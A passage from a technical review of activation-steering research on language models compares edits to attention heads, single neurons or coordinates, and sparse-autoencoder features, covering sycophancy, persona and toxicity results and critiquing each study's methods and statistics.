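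The head edit also transferred to two other question sets, though unevenly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On ARC, a set of science questions, it fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama. The system prompt lowered Llama's MMLU rate slightly more than the head edit did, to 58.3%. These tests did not include the other two sites, so they don't show that head edits transfer better than edits elsewhere.

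### How many answers changed

The TruthfulQA percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the full set. If the test set was that size, unedited Gemma got 86 first answers right and abandoned 35 of them. With head steering, it got 90 right and abandoned 31. The abandonment rate fell by 6.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. Llama went from abandoning 44 of 85 to abandoning 21 of 84, a fall of nearly four standard errors.

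With the edit, Gemma's correct second answers rose from 70 to 88. Eight of the extra 18 were correct first answers that it kept, and the other ten were wrong first answers that it corrected. So the edit may have helped Gemma reconsider its answers more than it helped Gemma keep correct ones. Llama's correct second answers rose from 61 to 81, and all of that gain came from keeping correct first answers.

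Genadi and colleagues ran a smaller test with a different split of the questions and a different judge. The results are labeled "sycophancy rate" but make sense only as accuracies. On that reading, second-answer accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.7% in Gemma and from 36.0% to 39.6% in Llama. If this split also had 164 questions, Gemma gained 16 correct answers and Llama gained 6. Llama's gain of 20 in the main test may therefore have been partly luck.

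The heads probably received more tuning than the other sites. The researchers searched a grid of strengths and numbers of heads, but for the residual stream and the MLPs they mostly varied the strength at one layer at a time. They also tried editing several MLP layers together in Llama, but only at one strength. The unedited Llama had the same accuracies in that trial as in the final comparison, which suggests that they tuned and tested on the same questions. If so, any extra tuning gave the heads more chances to score well by luck.

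Using probe weights as the steering direction may also have put the residual stream at a disadvantage, since they did much worse there than difference-in-means vectors in *AxBench*. A fairer comparison would use difference-in-means vectors at every site, with the same number of tuning trials for each. The present result supports the narrower claim that probe directions steer sycophancy better in heads than elsewhere, at least in Llama.

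Genadi and colleagues found that the heads where probes perform best attend mostly to the user's complaint and the model's apology. They suggest that steering these heads works because it makes the model pay less attention to both. This explanation is incomplete because the edit shifts a head's output after the head has computed where to attend, so it can change attention only in later layers.

Steering vectors may owe little of their effect to changes in where heads attend. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal in three models, froze the attention weights at every layer during steering and lost only about 9% of the performance. The vectors worked mainly by changing the information that heads carry. Directly changing where heads attend requires a different kind of edit. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), for example, trains small matrices that are added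 to the weights of the attention blocks. Their effect varies with the context, but they don't single out a few heads.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, some of the same researchers later trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle and looked for directions that indicate whether its reasoning can still reach the answer. These directions were most stable from token to token in the heads, which made heads look promising, but no direction at any site reliably improved the model's reasoning. Much larger models may behave differently.

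### Three heads for persona and style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for editing very few heads. They used the persona-vectors recipe for six traits, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The search for the right layer compared the directions of persona vectors computed before and after every attention block and MLP. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant. Steering that block's output also had a large effect on the traits.

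They then scored the heads in that block. If vᵢ is the part of the block's persona vector v that comes from head i, the head's score is

sᵢ = vᵢ · v.

Each head's score is the dot product of its contribution with v. The contributions add up to v, so the scores add up to v · v, and each score measures how much of v the head accounts for. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Then v is (4, 1), and the scores are 13, 1 and 3, which add up to 17. The first head accounts for about three quarters of v.

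In each model, the same three heads scored highly for nearly every trait. Izawa and colleagues call these style modulation heads. (Hallucination in Qwen used three different heads, in layer 19.) When the researchers told Qwen to adopt a persona and set the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, the trait scores fell sharply while coherence stayed stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect.

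For the main comparison, they steered at five places and measured the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Adding and removing six traits makes 12 tests per model. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of the 12 tests in Qwen and 9 in Llama. When they made Qwen humorous, for example, the heads scored 60.7 and the best residual-stream edit scored 29.6. The exceptions in Llama were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, an edit to the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

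This comparison separates granularity from other choices unusually well. Adding a vector to the three heads, to the whole attention output, or to the residual stream just after attention changes the model at the same point. All three are one-dimensional edits that use difference-in-means vectors, and they differ only in which contributions they include. Leaving out the other heads' contributions usually helped, which is good evidence that those contributions contained unwanted material.

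Editing the residual stream after the MLP, the more usual choice, did worst overall, but it may not have been tested at its best layer. The researchers chose the layers for the comparison because attention edits worked well there. In Llama they compared the sites at layer 14, although their earlier tests had steered the residual stream at layer 16, which previous work had found most effective.

When Izawa and colleagues added harmful traits, editing the residual stream sometimes reduced accuracy less than editing heads did, on MMLU and on a test of following instructions. But MMLU is a poor measure of whether the model's text still makes sense. For every trait except hallucination, steering the residual stream changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the model's writing incoherent.

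The pattern was also less clear in two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B. Both have heads that strongly affect style, but these heads are spread over several layers. Judging by the directions of the persona vectors, no single layer stood out.

### Choosing heads by the words they write

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, choose heads by their effect on the model's vocabulary. A language model's last step is a matrix with one direction for each token, and moving the residual stream along a token's direction makes that token more likely. The method, LocUS, uses these directions in three stages:

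1. Compare the texts that have the property with those that lack it, and collect about 140 words that are unusually common in one set or the other.
2. For each head, rebuild its outputs from at most 50 of the directions for those words. Keep the heads whose outputs this explains unusually well, meaning more than two standard deviations above the average head.
3. Within each kept head, confine the difference-in-means vector to the part that 20 of the word directions can express.

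For film reviews, one selected head wrote mainly along the directions for "really", "terrible", "quite" and "great". In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method selected 32 to 49 of roughly 1,000 heads.

Tallini and colleagues tested LocUS in three models on reducing toxicity, turning positive film reviews negative and suppressing sycophancy. In the nine tests, LocUS beat difference-in-means steering at every layer in eight, inference-time intervention in eight and the style modulation heads in seven. Selecting heads accounted for most of the gain over whole-layer steering, even without the third stage. The researchers suggest that a probe finds heads that detect a property, while their score finds heads that write it.

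MMLU barely changed, but LocUS often made ordinary text harder for the model to predict. The study measures this by perplexity on the openings of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better, and allows up to twice the original value. For sycophancy in DeepSeek-7B, LocUS cut the trait score from 57.0 to 14.9 and raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4. Whole-layer steering cut the score only to 41.5 and raised perplexity to 11.4. We can't tell from these figures which method does less damage for the same effect.

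The toxicity results for Mistral-7B are close to a matched comparison, because both methods had a perplexity of 8.2. With LocUS, 2% of replies were toxic, compared with 6% for whole-layer steering. MMLU accuracy was also slightly higher with LocUS, at 62.1% compared with 61.4%.

Neither perplexity nor MMLU measures whether the steered model's own writing is coherent. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU can miss a complete collapse, so a study like this one needs a direct coherence score. The whole-layer baseline could also have been stronger. In a separate toxicity test, with vectors built from a different set of comments, whole-layer steering used the highest available strength in two of the three models, and perplexity was still well below the limit.

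The failure on Llama is harder to explain. No method in the LocUS study, including intervening on the style modulation heads, noticeably reduced sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Izawa and colleagues suppressed the same trait in the same model by intervening on three heads. The two studies used different judges, reply lengths and procedures for building the vectors. Until someone reconciles the results, it seems unwise to attribute the failure to either the heads or the model.

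### Whether other heads cancel the edit

If other heads compensate when one head changes, an edit to a few heads might achieve little. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, when it has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three heads copy that name to the output. When researchers disable them, later heads make up part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of this repair to two heads that normally make the model's current prediction less likely. These two heads suppress the name less when the copying heads are disabled, because the name is then a weaker prediction.

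When an attention head is disabled, later components often compensate, but only partly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) disabled heads one at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of text, and found this partial compensation for many of the heads in late layers.

Whether this threatens steering depends on how the compensation works. If other components switch on only when a head's signal changes, they could cancel a small edit completely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these components already oppose the head's signal before any edit, in proportion to its strength.

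Suppose a head adds 1 unit to the output and a later component always subtracts 0.4 units for each unit from the head, leaving 0.6. Disabling the head removes both terms, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The later component seems to have made up for 40% of the loss, although its rule never changed. If we raise the head's signal by 2 units, the output rises by 1.2. The later component reduces the effect of any edit to the head by 40% but doesn't cancel it entirely, so we can make up the difference with a stronger edit.

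Ahmad and colleagues tested this by setting a component's signal to full strength, zero and fully reversed, and fitting a line to the later components' responses. The line predicted responses at two intermediate settings, typically to within 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach fit the pattern, and all seven counteracted the signal. In four larger models, 68 of 81 later components fit it, of which 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. However, in the larger models they changed signals from MLP neurons, and they weakened or reversed those signals but never raised them above normal. Applying the rule to steering that strengthens a head therefore requires some extrapolation.

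Researchers measure the model's final text, so steering results already include the effect of any compensation. Compensation may help explain why Izawa and colleagues needed higher strengths for three heads than for the whole layer, though editing fewer heads would have required higher strengths anyway. It gives no reason to prefer a whole-layer edit, because later components read only the residual stream and respond the same way to a given vector whether a researcher adds it through three heads or directly to the stream.

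## The case for editing single neurons or coordinates

An edit to a single attention head can change 128 numbers, and an edit to a whole layer can change thousands. Supporters of editing single neurons or coordinates argue that only some of these numbers help with a given task, while the rest do nothing or do harm. If so, changing only the helpful ones should work better and require fewer changes.

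### Three meanings of "neuron"

Papers use "neuron" for three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others. The main conclusions of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) are about hidden units of the MLP. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any coordinate. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" only for a row of a weight matrix and calls a column an "atomic unit".

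A small example shows how rows and columns differ. Suppose a matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), and its input is x = (2, 1). Working by rows, the outputs are 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 and 3·2 + 0·1 = 6. Working by columns gives the same answer as a sum of vectors:

Wx = 2·(1, 3) + 1·(2, 0) = (4, 6).

Each input coordinate sets how much of one column goes into the output. Raising the first coordinate from 2 to 3 adds another copy of (1, 3), so the output becomes (5, 9).

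The inputs to the last matrix of an MLP are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and its columns are the neurons' fixed output vectors. An atomic unit of that matrix is therefore an MLP neuron. But AUSteer, the method Feng and colleagues propose, seems to edit other places. One version changes some of the 128 numbers inside an attention head, each of which scales a column of the head's output matrix. The other changes coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which moves the residual stream along one axis. For Llama-2-7B, they count 4,096 coordinates per MLP block, which is the width of the output, whereas the hidden layer has 11,008 neurons.

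### How AUSteer chooses and scales coordinates

AUSteer needs pairs of examples, such as a question followed by its correct answer and the same question followed by a wrong one. It then works in four steps:

1. Run the model on up to 1,000 pairs and record every coordinate at the chosen kind of site in all layers.
2. For each coordinate, compute r⁺, the share of pairs in which it is higher for the correct answer, and r⁻, the share in which it is lower. The larger of the two is the coordinate's score.
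3. Rank the coordinates from all layers together and keep the top k, with k at most 100.
4. While the model runs, multiply each chosen coordinate x. If r⁺ is larger than r⁻, x becomes x + αr⁺x. Otherwise x becomes x − αr⁻x.

Suppose one coordinate has these values on five pairs:

| Pair | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
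| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |

The coordinate is higher for the correct answer in four of five pairs, so r⁺ = 0.8, r⁻ = 0.2 and the score is 0.8. With α = 10, x becomes x + 8x = 9x, so an activation of 0.5 becomes 4.5.

The score counts how often the two values differ in the same direction, regardless of how much they differ. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so ranking coordinates by the size of the difference would favour late layers. Counting avoids this bias but requires many pairs. With only five pairs, one in sixteen coordinates unrelated to the task would get a perfect score by chance. On Gemma-2-9B, 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000.

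The scaling rule can push negative activations toward the wrong answer. If a coordinate is −0.5 for the correct answer and −0.9 for the wrong one, it counts as higher for the correct answer. Multiplying −0.5 by 9 then gives −4.5, which is further in the direction of the wrong answer. The scaling can also reverse the sign of coordinates that are usually lower for the correct answer, although Feng and colleagues describe it as preserving sign. For example, with r⁻ = 0.8 and α = 10, x becomes −7x.

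### One coordinate on BoolQ

To show that a block's coordinates have different effects, Feng and colleagues edited every fourth coordinate in one head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one at a time, while the model answered yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. For comparison, they edited the head with inference-time intervention and with SADI, an earlier method that scales activations in selected heads.

| Edit | Accuracy on BoolQ |
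|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| Inference-time intervention | 71.56% |
| SADI | 73.70% |
| Coordinate 84 alone | 74.53% |

Other single coordinates lowered accuracy. Scaling four helpful coordinates together did better than scaling coordinate 84 alone, and including two harmful ones made the result worse. The same pattern appeared in other heads and in MLP outputs.

The result for coordinate 84 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen that coordinate using the same questions they scored it on. They describe no separate set of questions for the sweep, and the unedited model's accuracy in it, 70.52%, matches its accuracy on the full test set of 3,270 questions. The lead over SADI is only 27 questions, or about one standard error on a test of this size, so the best of 32 similar edits could easily gain that much by luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation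 for the 131-question improvement over the unedited model.

The block methods also did better when they could edit more than this one head. On the same test set, inference-time intervention scored 74.10%, SADI 74.35% and contrastive activation addition, which edits a whole layer, 74.98%.

It is also unclear what the edit improves. On a sample question whose answer was "yes", scaling coordinate 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the coordinate favours the right answer. But if the unedited model answers "no" too often, any edit that favours "yes" will raise accuracy without making the model better at reading the question. Separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" questions would help settle this.

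### Results on other models

The main experiments cover three models and five tasks, three on common sense and two on arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Inference-time intervention | 59.0% | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 58.5% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| SADI, heads | 59.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
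| AUSteer, heads | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| AUSteer, MLP outputs | 61.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

On every task in every model, at least one version of AUSteer had the highest score. AUSteer also raised accuracy on larger models, by 0.6 to 1.8 points on the three common-sense tasks for Llama-3.3-70B, though there it was compared only with no steering. In free writing, it reduced Llama-2's toxicity more than SADI did. It may be less useful for bringing a given concept into ordinary replies, since it is missing from Yang and colleagues' table of methods that raised Gemma-2-2B's *AxBench* score by at least 0.1.

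Feng and colleagues searched both α and k from 1 to 100 for each task, apparently on the test questions. This probably made little difference, because when they used only 100 questions to choose the settings, the average on Llama-2 fell from 61.3% to 61.0%, still above the 59.5% of a fully tuned SADI.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from editing smaller units. The closest comparison in the table is between SADI and the head version of AUSteer, since both scale activations inside heads. AUSteer's advantage is 0.2 points on Llama-2, 0.8 on Gemma-2 and 2.4 on Qwen3. The MLP version has a larger advantage on Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but it also edits a different site.

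The way the chosen coordinates change matters about as much. On Gemma-2, replacing the scaling with a constant shift reduced the MLP version's average from 84.0% to 82.1%, the same as SADI's average. The choice of coordinates clearly matters too, since choosing them at random gave 79.1%, only slightly better than no steering.

The most direct test of "less is more" varies only the number of coordinates edited. On COPA, where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, unedited Llama-2 scored 70.8%. With AUSteer, it scored 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates edited, 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000.

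This shows that AUSteer works best on a few coordinates, but it doesn't show that whole-layer edits work badly. AUSteer scales every coordinate it includes by a large factor, even one that differs only slightly between correct and wrong answers, whereas a difference-in-means vector barely moves such a coordinate. Contrastive activation addition changed all 4,096 coordinates of a layer and scored 75.2% on COPA, higher than AUSteer scored with 500 coordinates.

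Changing fewer coordinates also doesn't always make an edit smaller. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100, and at those strengths, a coordinate with r⁺ = 0.9 becomes 8 to 91 times its normal value. Scaling 100 coordinates in proportion to their current values can move the activations in up to 100 dimensions, whereas adding a difference-in-means vector moves them in only one.

### How many neurons carry a behaviour

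Arora and colleagues asked how many MLP neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They measured agreement by comparing the scores the model gives the right and wrong verbs before it picks the next token.

They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. A good circuit has to pass two tests:

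- **Faithfulness:** when every MLP neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, the preference should stay as strong as in the full model. A perfect score is 1.
- **Completeness:** when the neurons in the circuit are fixed at their averages instead, the preference should disappear. A perfect score is 0.

They ranked the neurons by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in whether the noun is singular or plural. A neuron scored highly if its activation differed between the two sentences and the preference was sensitive to that activation. They estimated the sensitivity with one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model, then ran the two tests on the original. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find the neurons and 40 others to test them.

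In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the roughly 460,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size. Results on Gemma-2 2B and 9B followed the same pattern.

Earlier studies had found neurons far less efficient than SAE features, partly because those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the hidden neurons instead. The MLP applies a non-linear function to each hidden neuron separately but not to the output coordinates, and they suggest that this makes training more likely to align concepts with individual hidden neurons. A better ranking method closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

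This makes AUSteer's results more surprising, because its MLP version seems to edit the output coordinates, which are a poor choice for finding small circuits. Scaling hidden neurons instead might work better, or AUSteer's tasks may need little more than shifting the model between a few possible answers.

Arora and colleagues also steered neurons directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores on the Dallas question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. They then varied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal value on 50 such questions. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the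 capital to the state.

A single neuron can therefore have a large and understandable effect. But these experiments change a behaviour the model already shows, on short prompts of a fixed form. They don't test whether editing neurons can add a new behaviour to ordinary writing, or what else the edits change.

### Why a powerful neuron may fail to control anything

Liu tries to explain why pushing one neuron changes a behaviour cleanly while pushing another only ruins the text. The normalisation step before each block makes later blocks respond to the direction of the residual stream, not its length.

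Let r be the stream at some layer and v the fixed output vector of a neuron there. An edit of size t changes the stream to r + tv. At the start, v is usually almost perpendicular to r. If g is the length of the push divided by the length of the stream, then

g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

and the cosine similarity between the edited stream and v is

c = g / √(1 + g²).

As t grows, c rises from 0 towards 1, and the stream's direction shifts from what the model was computing towards v. Liu calls the point where the behaviour changes the trigger, and the point where the text collapses the ceiling. The neuron gives usable control only if the trigger comes before the ceiling.

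One neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B has a wide gap between its trigger, at c = 0.32, and its ceiling, at c = 0.84. A suitable push on this neuron made the model answer English questions in Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt asked for English only. Close to the ceiling, the output was still Chinese but degenerated into repetition, so a test that checked only for Chinese characters would have counted it as a success.

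Suppose the stream has length 100 and the neuron's vector has length 2. A cosine of 0.32 then requires g of about 0.34, or t = 17, and a cosine of 0.84 requires g of about 1.55, or t = 77. Any t between 17 and 77 gives fluent Chinese. If another behaviour needed a cosine of 0.9, t would have to be 103, and the text would stop being fluent before the behaviour appeared.

A longer output vector doesn't help. If the vector had length 4, the same push would turn the stream further, but the trigger and the ceiling would both occur at half the value of t. A neuron can therefore have a strong effect on the model without being able to produce the behaviour. That depends on whether later layers turn its direction into the behaviour early enough. Ten other neurons in the same layer, tested at matched doses, all left the model writing fluent English.

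The example also shows that editing one neuron can be a large intervention. Even at the trigger, the push is about a third as long as the whole residual stream. In a more extreme test, Feng and colleagues multiplied single coordinates by up to 100,000. The model's next-word probabilities settled on a fixed pattern for each coordinate, as we would expect once one direction is much larger than the rest.

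Liu acknowledges that the rule about the trigger and the ceiling is close to a definition of control, so its value depends on predicting the two points in advance. The ceiling is fairly predictable. For randomly chosen neurons in five Qwen and Llama models, the text collapsed, on average, when the push was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream. The trigger still has to be measured. In a test on 15 other neurons, forecasts of whether a usable gap would exist between the trigger and the ceiling were right for 11, but always forecasting a gap would have been right for 10.

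Whether a neuron appears to work also depends on how much of the output one reads. Between c = 0.30 and 0.70, the model switched to Chinese at the first token, but at 0.20 the switch took 96 tokens. Researchers who read only the first few words, or give every neuron the same activation, could reject a neuron that works.

It is also hard to know which neurons to try. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent when Liu ranked neurons by how strongly a tiny change would affect the next token. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons by sensitivity in the circuit study, but they were looking for neurons that already contribute to a behaviour. The language neuron starts a behaviour that is absent, and only after a large push. Liu found it by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. Similar searches for two other harmless behaviours found no single neuron that controlled them.

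### The objection from superposition

Under superposition, most coordinates take part in several concepts, so scaling one disturbs them all. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a behaviour lies along a random direction in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. The 100 coordinates that matter most to this direction make up about 17% of its squared length. The best edit confined to them would cause about 2.2 units of off-target movement for each unit of target movement. With only the best single coordinate, the figure would be about 17.

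But concepts need not lie along random directions. An MLP's hidden layer makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons, and the circuits of about 200 neurons suggest that this happens for at least some tasks. Arora and colleagues add that SAEs, the usual alternative, have reconstruction errors and can split one concept across several features. They recommend trying neurons first until researchers better understand which units a model uses.

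This is a good answer for MLP neurons but a weaker one for the coordinates that AUSteer edits in MLP outputs. Feng and colleagues found that the coordinates chosen for seven different tasks hardly overlap, which they interpret as specialisation. However, each list contains at most 100 coordinates out of well over 100,000, so a coordinate could matter a good deal to a second task without appearing on that task's list.

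Feng and colleagues report each edit's results only on the task they tuned it for, so an edit that improves answers to BoolQ could make the model worse at arithmetic without affecting any of their scores. A better test would apply the edit chosen for one task while the model performs a different one.

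## The case for editing sparse-autoencoder features

Because of superposition, single coordinates don't correspond cleanly to concepts, so supporters of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) want to find the directions that do and edit those instead. An SAE learns a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions. A language model then labels each direction based on the texts where it is most active. In principle, a developer can search the labels for a concept and strengthen or weaken it with little effect on the others.

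*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was already selling.

The premise is strongest for the residual stream, because the reason to expect concepts to align with single MLP neurons does not apply to the stream's coordinates.

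### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns the encoder weights eᵢ, the offsets bᵢ, the constant vector c and the directions dᵢ. The directions are the dictionary. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

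loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises large activations, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction stops the SAE from shrinking the penalty by making activations small and directions long.

The earlier example of three concepts in two coordinates shows why this can work. Suppose only the second concept is present, with strength 2, so x is 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74). Both coordinates are nonzero, and neither identifies the concept. Suppose also that the SAE has learned the three concept directions and uses them as both encoder and decoder weights, with no offsets. The dot products of x with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only the second feature stays active, and the decoder recovers x.

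The penalty is lower for these directions than for others that could also rebuild x. A dictionary containing (−1, 0) and (0, 1) would need activations of 1 and 1.74, for a penalty of 2.74λ, compared with 2λ for the concept's own direction.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at Claude's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working ones.

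Most of the tests below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each SAE's encoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, and its loss penalizes the number of active features rather than the sum of their activations.

### What a single feature can do

The best evidence for feature steering is still a set of demonstrations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Chinese, Russian and Greek text. When the researchers set it to 10 times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

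Another feature responds to mistakes in computer code. It was active on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. With the feature set to 3 times its maximum activation, Claude predicted an error message for code that had no error. At −5 times the maximum, Claude ignored a real bug and predicted the output of the corrected program, and after a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code without the bug.

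In this second case, the feature seems to represent something abstract, and pushing it in opposite directions has opposite effects that make sense. This is hard to explain as the model just repeating a particular word. But the researchers chose these features partly because they were easy to interpret, and they did not compare feature steering with a difference-in-means vector or a prompt. The demonstrations show that some features work extremely well as controls, but they don't show how many do.

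### Clamping a feature and adding its direction

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value α. At each token, the procedure has four steps:

1. Encode x to get the feature activations, and decode them to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Set the chosen feature's activation to α and leave the other activations alone.
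4. Decode again, add e back, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

The decoder adds up its directions, so changing one activation from f to α changes its output by (α − f)d. The edited vector is therefore

x̂ + (α − f)d + e = x + (α − f)d.

Because the reconstruction error e cancels out, the edit moves the activation x only along the feature's direction. If researchers left out e, they would also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which could be up to 35% of the variance in Claude's case.

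A simpler method than clamping adds αd, a multiple of the feature's direction d, to the stream at every token and never runs the encoder. Suppose α is 8, and the feature is at 0 on one token and 3 on another. Clamping adds 8d to the first and 5d to the second, which puts the feature at 8 on both. The simpler method adds 8d to each, which gives 8 and 11. Clamping can also switch the feature off, since setting α to 0 removes 3d from the second token and leaves the first unchanged.

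Wu and colleagues tested both methods in *AxBench*, and adding worked better, with an average score of 0.165 against 0.088 for clamping. The gap was much smaller at layer 31 of the larger Gemma model, where adding scored 0.140 and clamping scored 0.120.

Oddly, they also found that clamping features at very low values affected the replies in much the same way as clamping them at very high values. Their printed formula might explain this, because it uses the feature's activation before the encoder sets low values to zero. For an inactive feature, that activation can be far below zero, so even a small α would add a large multiple of d. If their code follows the formula, the result is only weak evidence against clamping the way Templeton and colleagues do.

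### SAE features on AxBench

Wu and colleagues took the concepts for *AxBench* from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with automatic labels. They sampled 500 concepts each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Using these concepts ought to help the SAEs, since each one comes with a feature that supposedly represents it.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers put it in front of each instruction. They fine-tuned the models in three ways on replies that express the concept. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1 is their jointly trained single direction. The methods scored as follows:

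| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
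| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen by examples | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

SAE features were not competitive, with an average score of 0.165. At most about one SAE-steered reply in six can have scored above zero. Prompting scored more than five times as high on average, and ReFT-r1, which also adds one direction at one layer, scored more than three times as high.

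Most of the advantage that difference-in-means vectors have over SAE features comes from the earlier layer in each model. At layer 31 of the larger model, difference-in-means won on only 52% of the concepts, counting ties as half a win. SAE features also did better on average than linear probes, even though the probes learned from labelled examples.

The SAEs were at a disadvantage on the smaller model because Gemma Scope had none for that model's instruction-tuned version. Wu and colleagues instead used SAEs trained on the base model, whose activations may differ. But the SAEs scored hardly any better on the larger model.

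SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. Supporters also often say that SAEs save the work of collecting labelled data, but that saving is now small, because the 144 examples that Wu and colleagues generated for each concept cost less than one cent.

Wu and colleagues blame the SAE's poor results partly on its labels. Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. A bad label hurts only the SAE, because the other methods learn from examples written to fit whatever label is given.

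For this reason they also tried choosing features without the labels. For each concept, they took the feature whose activations best separated training examples with the concept from those without it. The SAEs' concept detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but steering got slightly worse. A feature that detects a concept well can therefore still be a poor choice for steering the model to produce it.

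### Features that detect and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) bases its reply to *AxBench* on the difference between what it calls input features, which mainly respond to certain words in the text, and output features, which mainly make the model write certain words.

To tell them apart, they first compare the feature's direction with the direction for each token in the model's final matrix, and list the 20 tokens that match best. The input score is the share of the words that most activate the feature that appear on this list. The output score requires an experiment. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", strengthen the feature by a large amount, and look at the model's predictions for the next token. They take the listed token that now ranks highest and compute

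P = (1 − r/V) × p,

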